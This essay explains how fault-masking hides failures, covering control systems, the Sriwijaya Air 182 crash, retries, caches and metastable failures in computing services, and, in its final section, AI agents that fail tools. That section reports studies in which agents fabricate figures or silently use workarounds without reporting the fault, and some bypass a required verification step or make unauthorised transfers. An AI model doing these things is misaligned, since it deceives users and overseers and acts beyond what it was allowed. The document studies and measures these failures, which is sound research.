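Fault-tolerant control keeps a system usable after part of it has failed. Passive designs use one fixed controller that copes with a range of faults without identifying them. Active designs diagnose the fault and then adapt. One active approach, called fault-hiding, leaves the original controller in place and inserts a block of software between it and the damaged equipment. If a sensor fails, the block supplies an estimate calculated from the other sensors (a "virtual sensor"). If an actuator fails, the block converts the controller's commands into commands that the remaining equipment can carry out (a "virtual actuator"). The controller then receives the signals it would get from a healthy system, so engineers do not have to redesign or retune it.

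Suppose the tank's pump has lost half its strength, and the block doubles every command to compensate. The growing leak now saturates the pump after 250 minutes. Without the block, the controller would have to double its own commands, and an alarm set at a controller output of 1 would sound after about 50 minutes. With the block, it sounds after 100. The pump's reserve is the same in both cases, but the block shortens the warning by 50 minutes and makes the pump look healthier than it is to anyone monitoring the controller's output. An alarm on the signal between the block and the pump would restore the earlier warning.

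An active design has at least diagnosed the fault, so its designers can easily have it notify the maintenance staff. A passive design makes no diagnosis and needs a separate monitor. A wrong diagnosis is harder to deal with, because integral action can hide it along with the fault. If the pump has lost only a fifth of its strength but the block doubles the commands, integral action still brings the level back to target.

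### The loss of Sriwijaya Air flight 182

On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 crashed into the Java Sea about five minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. Two automatic systems had been compensating for a stuck thrust lever. KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigation agency, published its final report in November 2022, and AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* (2022) reproduces long extracts from it.

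The autothrottle moves the two thrust levers to control engine power, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold the chosen course. At 07:38:40 UTC, as the aircraft climbed through 8,100 feet, it needed less power. The left lever began to move back, but the right one stayed where it was because of friction or binding in the mechanism. The autothrottle compensated by moving the left lever further than normal, and the aircraft settled at about 238 knots, climbing at about 2,000 feet a minute. The right engine was now producing more thrust than the left, which pushed the aircraft to the left, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to counter this.

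The crew had asked for a right turn to avoid bad weather, so they expected the aircraft to bank right. The figures below combine KNKT's timeline with engine speeds from *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*, a summary of the final report.

| Time | Left engine speed | Right engine speed | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:38:40 | 92.3% | 91.8% | 20° right |
| 07:39:19 | 81.5% | 91.8% | 15° right |
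| 07:39:40 | 67.5% | 91.8% | 15° right |
| 07:39:48 | 59.3% | 91.8% | level |
| 07:39:54 | 49% | 91.8% | 7° left |
| 07:40:03 | 35.1% | 91.8% | 37° left |

At 07:39:40, the wheel was 19° to the right and the autopilot had reached the limit of its control over the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft. At 07:39:59, the wheel was still at 19°, but the aircraft had rolled to 24° left. The autopilot had masked the fault for a minute. The bank reached 37° left and set off a warning 23 seconds after the autopilot reached its limit.

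Two seconds later, the captain operated a trim switch, which disconnected the autopilot and removed the force that had been opposing the roll. The wheel then moved left for four seconds, which made the roll worse. KNKT thought that the captain, feeling the wheel turned right and not checking the attitude display, might have assumed that the aircraft was banking too far right. Bainbridge had warned of this kind of late, unprepared takeover. The right lever stayed at climb power until about ten seconds before the end of the recording.

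#### The monitor that acted late

The aircraft had a monitor for this fault. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737-300, -400, and -500 Series Airplanes* (2000) had required the monitor in the United States after eight incidents in which thrust became unequal and pilots intervened late. In six of them the aircraft banked more than 30°, and in two it rolled past 40° before the crew recognised the problem. Boeing had issued a procedure for pilots in 1994, but the FAA judged this insufficient because crews may not notice an abnormality that develops slowly.

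The monitor disconnects the autothrottle if the engines' calculated thrust differs too much while the autopilot is making a large roll correction. A correction counts as large when the spoilers, wing panels that help the ailerons, are deflected by at least 2.5°. The monitor thus combines an alarm on a controller's output with a comparison of the engines.

According to KNKT, all the conditions for disconnecting the autothrottle were met at 07:39:40, when the calculated spoiler deflection was 3.7°. The autothrottle disconnected 30 seconds later, at 07:40:10, after a pilot had turned the wheel beyond the autopilot's limit. The investigators thought it possible that the monitor had been receiving too low a value for the right spoiler. The flight recorder did not store spoiler positions, so they relied on calculations that assumed the controls were normally adjusted. They reached the explanation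 by elimination, because the other inputs appeared sound and the monitor had also reacted late on a flight in March 2020, when the aircraft had a different autothrottle computer.

KNKT could not determine why the value might have been low. *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (satcom.guru, 2022), by former Boeing avionics engineer Peter Lemme, attributes it to a badly adjusted sensor, but the investigators listed this as one of several possibilities, including a badly adjusted actuator and a damaged linkage. Lemme also argues that the autopilot would have kept control if the autothrottle had disconnected on time. This is plausible, since the left engine would not have lost further power, but the autopilot was already at its limit, so the margin would have been thin.

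The monitor could also have a hidden fault. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021) deals with a broken wire from the flap sensor, which can disable the monitor without warning. The FAA considered such a break highly unlikely to have caused the accident, but ordered a test at least every 2,000 flight hours. Its 2022 directive of the same title requires repeated tests for a failed spoiler sensor, a fault that only a maintenance check can reveal.

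A third problem, on the related 737-300 and -400, can occur without a broken part. FAA's 2024 directive, also under that title, explains that permitted variations in the adjustment of the flight controls could keep the spoilers below the deflection the monitor requires. As with the alarm set above the worn pump's greatest output, the monitored effort might never reach the threshold. The remedy includes adding new wiring and removing a mechanical device that limits the force on the ailerons, with labour estimated at up to $850 per aircraft.

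#### What the crew could have noticed

KNKT concluded that the crew had enough time and information to notice the problem. The levers were visibly apart, the engine instruments showed different values, and the attitude display showed the right bank disappearing. The pilots could have returned to monitoring the flight path during the 17 seconds between two routine callouts, at 07:39:37 and 07:39:54. KNKT could not establish what they were doing in that time. It suggested that trust in the automation might have reduced the pilots' attention, and that the wheel's position might have confirmed their belief that the aircraft was turning right.

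Pilots could therefore see the autopilot's control inputs, but a wheel turned to the right could mean that the autopilot was either entering a normal turn or countering a roll to the left. In a normal turn, the wheel returns to the centre once the bank is established. To tell the two apart, a pilot had to notice how long the wheel stayed to one side or compare its position with the attitude display.

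In KNKT's simulator sessions, pilots in Jakarta had enough time to recognise that the aircraft was leaving its path, but pilots in both Jakarta and Las Vegas did not notice the separated levers until they scanned the engine instruments. The accident aircraft's history also suggests that crews do not reliably notice this fault. Its flight data showed seven earlier lever splits, and none of the pilots noticed one until something else drew their attention. According to satcom.guru, the lever freed itself in five of the seven cases and the crews never knew.

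In the other two cases, the pilots noticed and corrected the fault. On 15 March 2020, a co-pilot found that the aircraft would not turn right, disconnected the autopilot and flew by hand. The captain then saw that the left lever was at idle. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft had banked 41° to the left. The same captain was flying on the day of the accident. On 7 January 2021, two days before the crash, another crew noticed uneven fuel levels, found the levers apart, lined them up and switched the autothrottle back on. Neither crew entered the event in the maintenance log, so the engineers got no new evidence from either flight.

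#### Sixty-five entries in the log

The log did contain other evidence. Since 2013, it had recorded 65 autothrottle problems and 61 cases of differing readings between the two engines, mostly during descent. Six entries described the right lever as slow to move to idle, and two as hard to move. Engineers responded to almost half of the autothrottle problems by cleaning electrical connectors. They also replaced several components and, once, the right engine, but the problems continued.

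Engineers usually ran the autothrottle's built-in self-test. When it found no fault, they signed off the repair without running the further interactive test. They also never examined the lever mechanism between the cockpit and the electronics bay, where the investigators believed the friction was. The self-test checked the electronics, so passing it did not show that the lever could move freely throughout a flight.

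The last weeks followed the same pattern. On 20 December 2020, engineers deferred an autothrottle problem, which was allowed because pilots can set the thrust by hand (TimesLIVE, *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash*, 2022). They replaced the computer and closed the entry on 30 December. When the problem returned on 3 January, they cleaned the computer's connections and got a good test result. It returned on 4 January, and the next day they cleaned a switch and closed the entry again. The levers split on 7 January and again on the accident flight.

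The airline had a maintenance control centre to look for recurring defects, but KNKT found no sign that the centre had alerted the ramp engineers to this one. The engineers probably treated each report as a new problem. The airline could have used recorded flight data to link the reports to the lever splits, but it analysed only a small share of its flights and had downloaded no data for one three-month period. KNKT recommended that the airline retrieve more data, and the airline has since added unequal thrust to the events it looks for in the recordings.

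## Retries, caches and spare components in computing services

In computing services, retries and spare servers hide faults by replacing whatever failed. A cache stores recent results and uses them to answer queries that would otherwise go to the database, which can hide how little load the service could carry without it.

### What four attempts hide

Suppose a program tries each request up to four times, and each attempt fails independently with probability p. The user sees an error only if all four attempts fail, which has probability p⁴. The program always makes the first attempt, and makes the second, third and fourth with probabilities p, p² and p³, so the average number of attempts is 1 + p + p² + p³ = (1 − p⁴)/(1 − p).

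| Attempts that fail | Requests that fail for users | Attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000001% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.11 |
| 20% | 0.16% | 1.25 |
| 32% | 1% | 1.45 |
| 50% | 6.25% | 1.88 |

An alarm set to sound when 1% of user requests fail stays silent until about 32% of attempts fail. If the failure rate of attempts rises from zero by one percentage point a day, the alarm sounds after about 32 days. An alarm set to sound when 5% of attempts fail would sound on the fifth day.

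Retries also use up spare capacity. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 attempts a second and receives 800 requests a second. If 20% of attempts fail, and a failed attempt takes as much work as a successful one, the load rises to 998 attempts a second. Almost no reserve is left, yet only one user request in 600 fails.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* that retries can mislead teams. He notes that adding retries lowers the everyday error rate, so it looks like an improvement, but it can also turn a small outage into a storm of repeated requests.

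The retry storm occurs because real failures are often correlated. If 10% of requests need a server that stays down throughout all four attempts, users see 10% errors instead of the 0.01% expected if each attempt failed independently, and the average number of attempts is 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. If the whole service is down, every request produces four attempts. Retries therefore hide concentrated faults much less well than scattered ones, and add load while the fault lasts. A small concentrated fault can still escape an alarm on the average error rate. If the same 0.5% of requests always fail, the error rate stays below 1% indefinitely, though the users who make those requests get no service.

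### When the monitor and the users disagree

A service usually has a monitor that checks whether each component works, and a recovery mechanism that restarts or replaces those that don't. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) define a gray failure as one in which a system appears unhealthy to at least one application that uses it but healthy to its own monitor. They drew on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and wrote that gray failure was behind most cloud incidents in their experience, though they gave no count.

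| | Applications find no problem | At least one application finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor finds no problem** | Healthy system, or a hidden fault that the system suppresses | Gray failure: users suffer and no repair starts |
| **Monitor finds a problem** | Early warning (or false alarm): repair can start before users suffer | Recognised failure, such as a crash: repair starts |

Gray failures often develop in three stages. First, the system suppresses a minor fault, and neither users nor the monitor detects a problem. Then the service degrades, and users notice but the monitor does not. Finally, the system goes down, and the monitor detects the failure too. A memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it, typically follows this course. Spare memory absorbs the leak, then the program slows down, then it crashes. In this sequence, the monitor never detects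 the problem before users do.

In some Azure incidents, a fault such as a driver bug caused severe network problems for virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent). The monitor relied on heartbeats, regular messages that show a machine is running. The heartbeats reached the monitor through a program on the same physical computer, so they did not depend on the virtual machine's external network connection. They continued despite the fault, so recovery did not start until a customer reported the problem.

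#### The server that kept rebooting

In another Azure incident, the recovery mechanism made the problem worse. A storage server was severely short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid the shortage from the storage manager, the program that decides where to store data. The manager kept sending data to the server until it crashed. The server rebooted, still short of capacity, and the manager sent it more data until it crashed again.

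Each reboot made the server look healthy again, but a failure detector eventually registered the repeated reboots and took the server out of service. It did not identify what was causing the crashes. Removing the server would have been right if the machine were broken, but here it reduced the storage in a system that was running short. The remaining servers had to take more data, more of them ran short, and they went through the same cycle until the failure spread through the system.

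#### When spare components stop helping

Spare components can make gray failures more common. Data centres have several core switches, so traffic can go around one that crashes, but a switch that silently drops some packets usually stays in use. If a request needs answers from m servers and each answer passes through one of n switches at random, the chance that the request uses a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ. With 100 servers, this is over 99% for either 4 or 16 switches, so one bad switch can delay nearly every request. If each switch has a 1% chance of dropping packets this way, the chance that at least one is bad rises from 3.9% with 4 switches to 14.9% with 16.

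Another approach is to mask gray failures completely, with protocols that give correct results as long as fewer than a third of the machines are faulty. Huang, Guo and colleagues, like Avižienis and colleagues, are concerned that if faults are masked but not detected, faulty machines may stay in place until there are too many for the protocol to tolerate.

With seven machines, such a protocol tolerates two faulty ones. Suppose each machine fails once a year on average, independently of the others. If nobody replaces them, the third failure comes after 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 years on average, or about six months. If someone replaces each failed machine within about a day, three are faulty at the same time only about once in 1,300 years. Common causes, such as a bad software update, would make the real interval much shorter, but most of the protection still comes from replacing failed machines, which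 depends on detecting the failures.

### Capacity that depends on a cache

A cache can hide the fact that a service has outgrown its database. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a class of failures that can follow. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache answers 90% of requests, the service can take up to 3,000 a second, because only 10% reach the database.

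Suppose traffic starts at 250 requests a second and grows by 10% a month. Within two months it passes 300, and the database could no longer carry the load without the cache. But the database receives only 30 requests a second at that point, so it looks almost idle. Traffic takes another two years to reach 3,000, and response times and error rates can stay normal throughout.

Suppose the cache restarts empty when traffic is at 2,000 requests a second. All 2,000 go to a database that can handle 300. Queues build up and most requests time out, meaning the application stops waiting. The application adds a result to the cache only if the database answers in time, so the cache stays nearly empty and the database stays overloaded even after the brief restart is over.

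This is a *metastable failure*. A temporary event, the trigger, pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger ends. Similarly, a full cache keeps itself full, so a system with a cache has one good loop and one bad one, and can stay in either indefinitely (Brooker, 2021).

Losing part of the cache can be enough to overload the database. At 2,000 requests a second, the database reaches its limit when the share answered by the cache drops from 90% to 85%. To recover from an empty cache, the operator may have to turn away 85% of the traffic until the cache fills up, or fill it another way. Luu and Yue report that in Yue's first six months at Twitter, during the company's early years, every restart of a single cache server caused what would later have counted as an incident of the highest severity. On a good day, 95% of outside requests still succeeded.

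### How close a system is to the edge

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues distinguish a stable state, in which a system always recovers once the trigger is gone, from a vulnerable state, in which it may not. The boundary between them is the normal capacity divided by the largest possible amplification of the overload. Retries amplify the load, other feedback loops reduce the capacity, and the two effects multiply when both happen.

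In the example with four attempts, retries can multiply the load by four, so a service that handles 1,000 attempts a second is certain to recover only if its normal load is below 250 requests a second. If clients can retry without limit, no load is low enough to guarantee recovery. A cap on retries raises the normal load at which recovery is still certain, and a budget for total retries limits the extra load more directly.

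A system operating above the boundary still recovers if, when the trigger ends, the amplification from retries is smaller than the ratio of capacity to normal load. At 800 requests a second that ratio is 1.25, which the retries reach when about 20% of attempts fail. An alarm set at a 1% user error rate would not yet have gone off.

Experiments on a database with three copies show that the margin can be narrow. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The experimenters took away most of the main server's processor capacity, then restored it.

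| Processor capacity removed | For how long | Normal load, requests a second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 s | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 s | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the failed run, clients made up to about 20,000 attempts a second, but only about 600 requests a second succeeded. A difference of two percentage points of processor capacity, or of one second, determined whether the system failed. An operator who had seen the system survive the first trigger would have had little reason to expect the second trigger to cause a failure.

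Detecting failed requests faster can make a system more vulnerable. In tests with a web application and a cache, the system was more vulnerable with a one-second timeout than with a two-second timeout. The shorter timeout detects a failed request sooner, but it also makes the application stop waiting for responses that would have arrived in time to refill the cache.

Once the loop has started, throughput can be misleading. Brooker describes a server that steadily completes requests after the clients have stopped waiting for them. Its throughput is high, but its *goodput*, the rate of useful work, is zero.

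### The 2022 survey of public incidents

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller organisations to find out whether metastable failures happen in practice. They looked for a temporary trigger, a loop that kept the problem going, and typical remedies such as turning away traffic. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable.

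About 45% of the triggers in the public cases were either engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes, or undiscovered bugs. Load spikes triggered about 35% of incidents according to the survey's text, but 11 of the 21 according to its list of cases. About 45% of incidents had more than one trigger. Retries were the most common sustaining loop, occurring in more than half of the cases. To recover, engineers turned away traffic in over half of the cases.

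The survey gives a range of 1.5 to 73.53 hours for the outages, but its list also includes two shorter ones, of 1.15 hours and about ten minutes. The median of the 18 recorded durations is about 5.6 hours. In the ten-minute case, the database was running at only 10% to 30% of its capacity, and this reserve let it recover by itself when the trigger ended. It was therefore not a metastable failure by the survey's own definition.

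These figures cover only failures serious enough for a public report, so they can't show how common metastable failures are among all incidents, or how many services have undetected vulnerabilities to them. Many reports also lacked detail, and the researchers marked some cases as only plausible.

In several of the incidents, automated monitoring alerted engineers after availability had dropped, so the overload was not especially hard to detect. But the monitoring had missed the earlier loss of reserve, when engineers could still have made the service safe without an outage.

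The Twitter case shows that warning signs may also appear early in the failure itself. During a test at peak load, a service's queue grew sharply about 48 minutes into the recording. The waiting requests took up more memory, so the software spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of memory that is no longer needed. This slowed its handling of requests, and the queue grew further.

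The share of successful requests fell gradually, and operators received an alert only when it crossed a threshold. They began to reduce the load at about 83 minutes. At 106 minutes they reduced it further, to more than 20% below its level before the peak, but the queue was still over 50% longer than before the peak. The service recovered only after a restart. An alarm on queue length or garbage collection could have warned the operators up to 35 minutes earlier, but both also vary with normal traffic, so they would have had to set the threshold carefully.

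### Predicting which settings are vulnerable

Load tests on a real service are slow and expensive, and the number of possible settings is enormous. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a series of models to decide which settings to test. A mathematical model gives a rough answer in seconds, and a simulation takes minutes. An emulation, which runs on real cloud equipment but replaces the service's actual work with delays, takes hours. A stress test of the real service comes last.

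In one simulation, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. The server recovers if its queue can hold only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it does not recover in the remaining half hour.

The reason is that a full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients give up long before the server reaches their requests. Their retries can turn 5 new requests a second into as many as 30 attempts, which keeps the queue full even though the server has twice the capacity it normally needs. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, so the server still answers in time. The smaller queue turns away more requests during the surge, but it can't hold enough old requests to keep the cycle of timeouts and retries going.

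*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model that tracks how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting for a retry. New arrivals lengthen the queue, and completed requests shorten it. A request likely to time out adds to the number waiting for a retry, and a retry puts a request back in the queue. For each combination of the two numbers, the model calculates the average direction of change. Plotting these directions as arrows shows an operator where the queue tends to empty and where it tends to stay full.

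In one example, a server that could handle 10 requests a second received 9.5. Without retries, it would have cleared a backlog of 100 requests in about 200 seconds, because it could complete 0.5 more requests a second than it received. With a nine-second timeout and three retries, the queue was still full 600 seconds after a temporary surge. Reducing arrivals to 8 a second let the server recover quickly.

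The model can also show which values of a setting are dangerous. With the other settings of this example held fixed, the system was metastable at arrival rates between 9 and 10.5 requests a second, timeouts between 5 and 10 seconds, and queue limits above 90. At lower arrival rates it always returned to a short queue, and at higher ones it was overloaded. These limits do not carry over to other systems. For example, the server studied by Isaacs and colleagues got stuck at half its capacity because it had a shorter timeout and more retries.

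A stuck queue in this model will eventually empty by chance, but that can take far too long to be useful. For a model of two connected servers, based on an industrial service, Alvaro and colleagues calculated a mixing time, which is roughly how long the system's starting state continues to matter, of 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months.

### Symptoms or causes

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that this line of research describes symptoms, such as high delays and little useful work, but overlooks the structure that causes them. They also point out that some metastable failures are not lasting overloads.

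One explanation for retry storms is a *metastable fault*, a cycle of components in which each one tends to return to its own normal state but can push the next one out of its normal state. In a retry storm, a client repeats its unanswered requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue in order and spends time on repeats of requests it has already answered. New requests then wait longer, so the client sends more repeats, even though both components are working as designed.

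Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their model, a metastable failure requires such a cycle. A cycle does not always lead to a failure, because the order of events determines whether it takes over. A server that handles first attempts before retries can break the cycle without turning users away, as can clients that wait longer after each failed attempt.

The main case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. When some servers crashed, the others became overloaded and missed their heartbeats. The manager treated them as crashed, put them to sleep and woke idle ones. Servers went to sleep at once but took longer to wake, so the number of active servers dropped further. When the new servers woke, they were overloaded too, and the manager replaced them. The number of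 active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

The proposed remedy is to delay each sleep command by more than the waking time plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds, so that replacements are running before any overloaded server stops. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that this works in a model of the system, assuming among other things that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. They did not report a trial on the platform.

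The criticism of earlier work is partly fair. Bronson and colleagues did look beyond symptoms, since they had already named the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause. But a definition based on overload would miss the oscillating servers, and searching for cycles gives designers something specific to check before a failure occurs.

### What an operator can use now

The models are already useful for choosing tests. Isaacs and colleagues applied them to several AWS services and gave the teams specific combinations of settings and load to try. Alvaro and colleagues report that the models let them reproduce metastable behaviour within hours instead of weeks. Operators can also use the models to compare remedies, for example by checking whether cutting traffic to 80% of capacity would be enough.

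Predictions of exact recovery times are less reliable. The mathematical model replaces individual timers with averages, and its results differed noticeably from the simulation's until Alvaro and colleagues adjusted its settings to fit. The simulation is also an approximation. In the emulated version of the 150-request example, the share of retries after the surge was 20% higher than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet found why. Isaacs and colleagues write that the predictions have little practical value until a test on the real service confirms them.

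None of these methods can predict when a trigger will occur. The AWS models mainly cover services that answer requests from a queue, and by 2025 the team had simulated at most three dependent services together. A model can become outdated when someone changes a timeout or a queue limit, so it needs the same upkeep as the service.

The search for cycles is similarly limited to the components that the designer has included. In one case cited by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat, and a thermal manager put it to sleep. The load balancer, which distributes work among servers, treated the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more work, which kept it hot. The link between the two programs was the server's temperature, which software designers rarely include in a model.

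## AI agents that work around failed steps

In an AI agent, the language model only produces text. When that text contains a request in an agreed format (a *tool call*), for example to query a database, other software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again and writes either another tool call or a final answer. Most users read only the final answer, so they don't learn about a problem in an earlier step unless the answer mentions it.

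### The path of a failed tool call

Suppose a shop asks an agent for its total sales in October, and the agent's query to the sales database goes wrong.

1. The database replies. In a *signalled failure*, the reply contains an error such as "permission denied". In an *unsignalled failure*, it looks like a normal result, for example a list of sales with half the rows missing.
2. The software around the model may act on an error before the model receives it, by repeating the query or adding advice to the error message.
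3. The model receives the reply as more text in the conversation. At this point, that text is all the information it has about the failure.
4. The model writes its next action. It can repeat or correct the query, substitute another source such as last night's backup, report that the figure is unavailable, or state a figure anyway.

Products handle step 2 differently. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) surveyed the documentation and code of agent software in October 2026. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance for the model. LangChain offers components for retries and for tool errors, and OpenAI's Agents SDK turns a crash inside a tool into a message to the model. The survey found no controlled test of any of these features. If an automatic retry succeeds, the conversation may contain no trace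 of the failure, so retries can hide an unreliable tool, as they do in other computing services.

Agent software also loses some errors by mistake. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and assigned 47 to a category for failure handling and robustness, which includes suppressed errors and recovery mechanisms that did not work. In one case, MindsDB did not pass on errors from a delete operation. The sample came from closed bug reports and completed code changes, so it leaves out suppressed errors that nobody has noticed.

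### Workarounds and fabrications

If the agent in the sales example has lost its permission to read the database, the task could end in any of these ways:

| What the agent does | Figure the user gets | Who learns of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that it cannot read the database | None | The user |
| Uses the backup and mentions the error | Correct | The user |
| Uses the backup and does not mention the error | Correct | Nobody |
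| States a figure that no tool supplied | Wrong | Nobody |

If an agent loses permission to read sales data and silently uses a backup instead, the user still gets a plausible figure, just as they would if the agent had made one up. Whoever should restore the permission doesn't learn of the fault. If someone deletes the backup three weeks later, the sales reports stop, and the staff have to trace a problem that is already three weeks old.

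A fabrication also passes on a wrong result, and there is no reserve to run out and reveal the fault. The agent can invent a new figure every month, so the fault may stay hidden until somebody checks a figure against another source. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gives the example of an agent that invents a file's contents and reports a successful download. Other programs may use such a file as input long after the conversation has ended.

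A workaround can also produce the requested result while skipping a safeguard. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to get around a required verification step. In a simulated payment task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing.

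### Nine faults, four agents

For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave agents 30 tasks in an isolated computer environment with real files, databases, a command line and a small web server. The minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven per task. Each task had a known answer that agents could reach another way if one call failed. The test software interfered with a chosen call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up on half the retries, while six other kinds of fault persisted.

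A separate model compared each final answer with the known answer. It counted an answer as correct even if the agent had used a workaround, and as fabricated if the agent presented a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The remaining runs were honest failures, in which the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. Each agent did 525 runs with a fault, 2,100 in total.

| Agent's model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
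|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Across all four agents, 63% of runs ended with an answer that could pass as normal, whether right or wrong. The grading did not record how many of the correct answers mentioned the fault, so the share of runs whose answers gave no sign of it was probably between 17% and 63%.

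The kind of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program ended with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
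| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault had no effect in 84 of the 307 runs in which it occurred, for example when the query returned only one row. However, all these rates may include some ordinary mistakes, because a wrong value counts as a fabrication whatever its cause.

These rates give a rough estimate of the detection delay. Suppose a tool stays broken, and each task that uses it has a chance h of ending in an honest failure and a chance f of ending in a fabrication. On average, the first honest failure comes at task 1/h, after f/h fabrications. The averages are 1.3 tasks and 0.2 fabrications for denied permission, and 4.5 tasks and 1.7 fabrications for partial data. This assumes that tasks are independent, no correct answer mentions the fault, and someone acts on the first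 report. An agent that runs the same task every day will often get the same result, so the fault may be discovered immediately or stay hidden for months.

### Silent ingestion

One agent in the experiment reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the correct total was $48,750. The tool had returned only half the rows, and $32,000 was the correct sum of those. No tool had supplied a total for all the rows.

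The researchers call this *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data as valid the first time it receives it, without a retry or a warning, and bases its answer on that data. They contrast this with another possible explanation, that an agent retries repeatedly and eventually makes something up. In runs with a persistent fault, agents fabricated 20.7% of the time if they had repeated a visibly failing call at most once, but only 7.0% if they had repeated it three or more times. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because partial data arrives without an error and gives the agent little reason to retry.

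A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only the reply:

| Reply from the tool | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Explicit denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Agents that received a denial instead of partial data fabricated less than half as often, and their rate of correct answers rose by 18.5 percentage points, even though they had less data. The denial probably prompted them to look for another route, while the partial data seemed good enough to use. The effect was small for Llama-3.1-8B, whose fabrication rate fell from 37% to 33%, and larger for DeepSeek-V4, whose rate fell from 25% to zero.

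### A checking agent and written reasoning

The Carnegie Mellon researchers also tested a checking agent based on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. After an error appears, the checking agent reviews every step and can send the working agent up to five corrections. When the working agent submits an answer, a program looks for the answer's main figures in the tool results. If the task calls for a sum, average or count, the program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. Finally, the checking model judges whether the answer addresses the question. If a check fails, the working agent gets one chance to revise its answer.

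The program is there because models are poor at this kind of check. An early version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

The final version cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Most of the improvement in correct answers came from the two Llama agents. Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The checking agent made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, in addition to the working agent's 11 steps.

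The checks were least effective on partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The step-by-step review starts only after an error, and in most of these runs no error appeared. The program does not solve this either, because if it recalculates the revenue from the half of the rows that the agent received, it gets $32,000 again.

Written reasoning gives an agent another chance to catch a fault. When the agents had to act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The share of correct answers stayed about the same, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. With partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%.

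The Carnegie Mellon finding seems to conflict with *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, in which reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families. However, that study compared different models, while the Carnegie Mellon experiment gave the same models different instructions. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* also judged detection by what the agent wrote next, so a model that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

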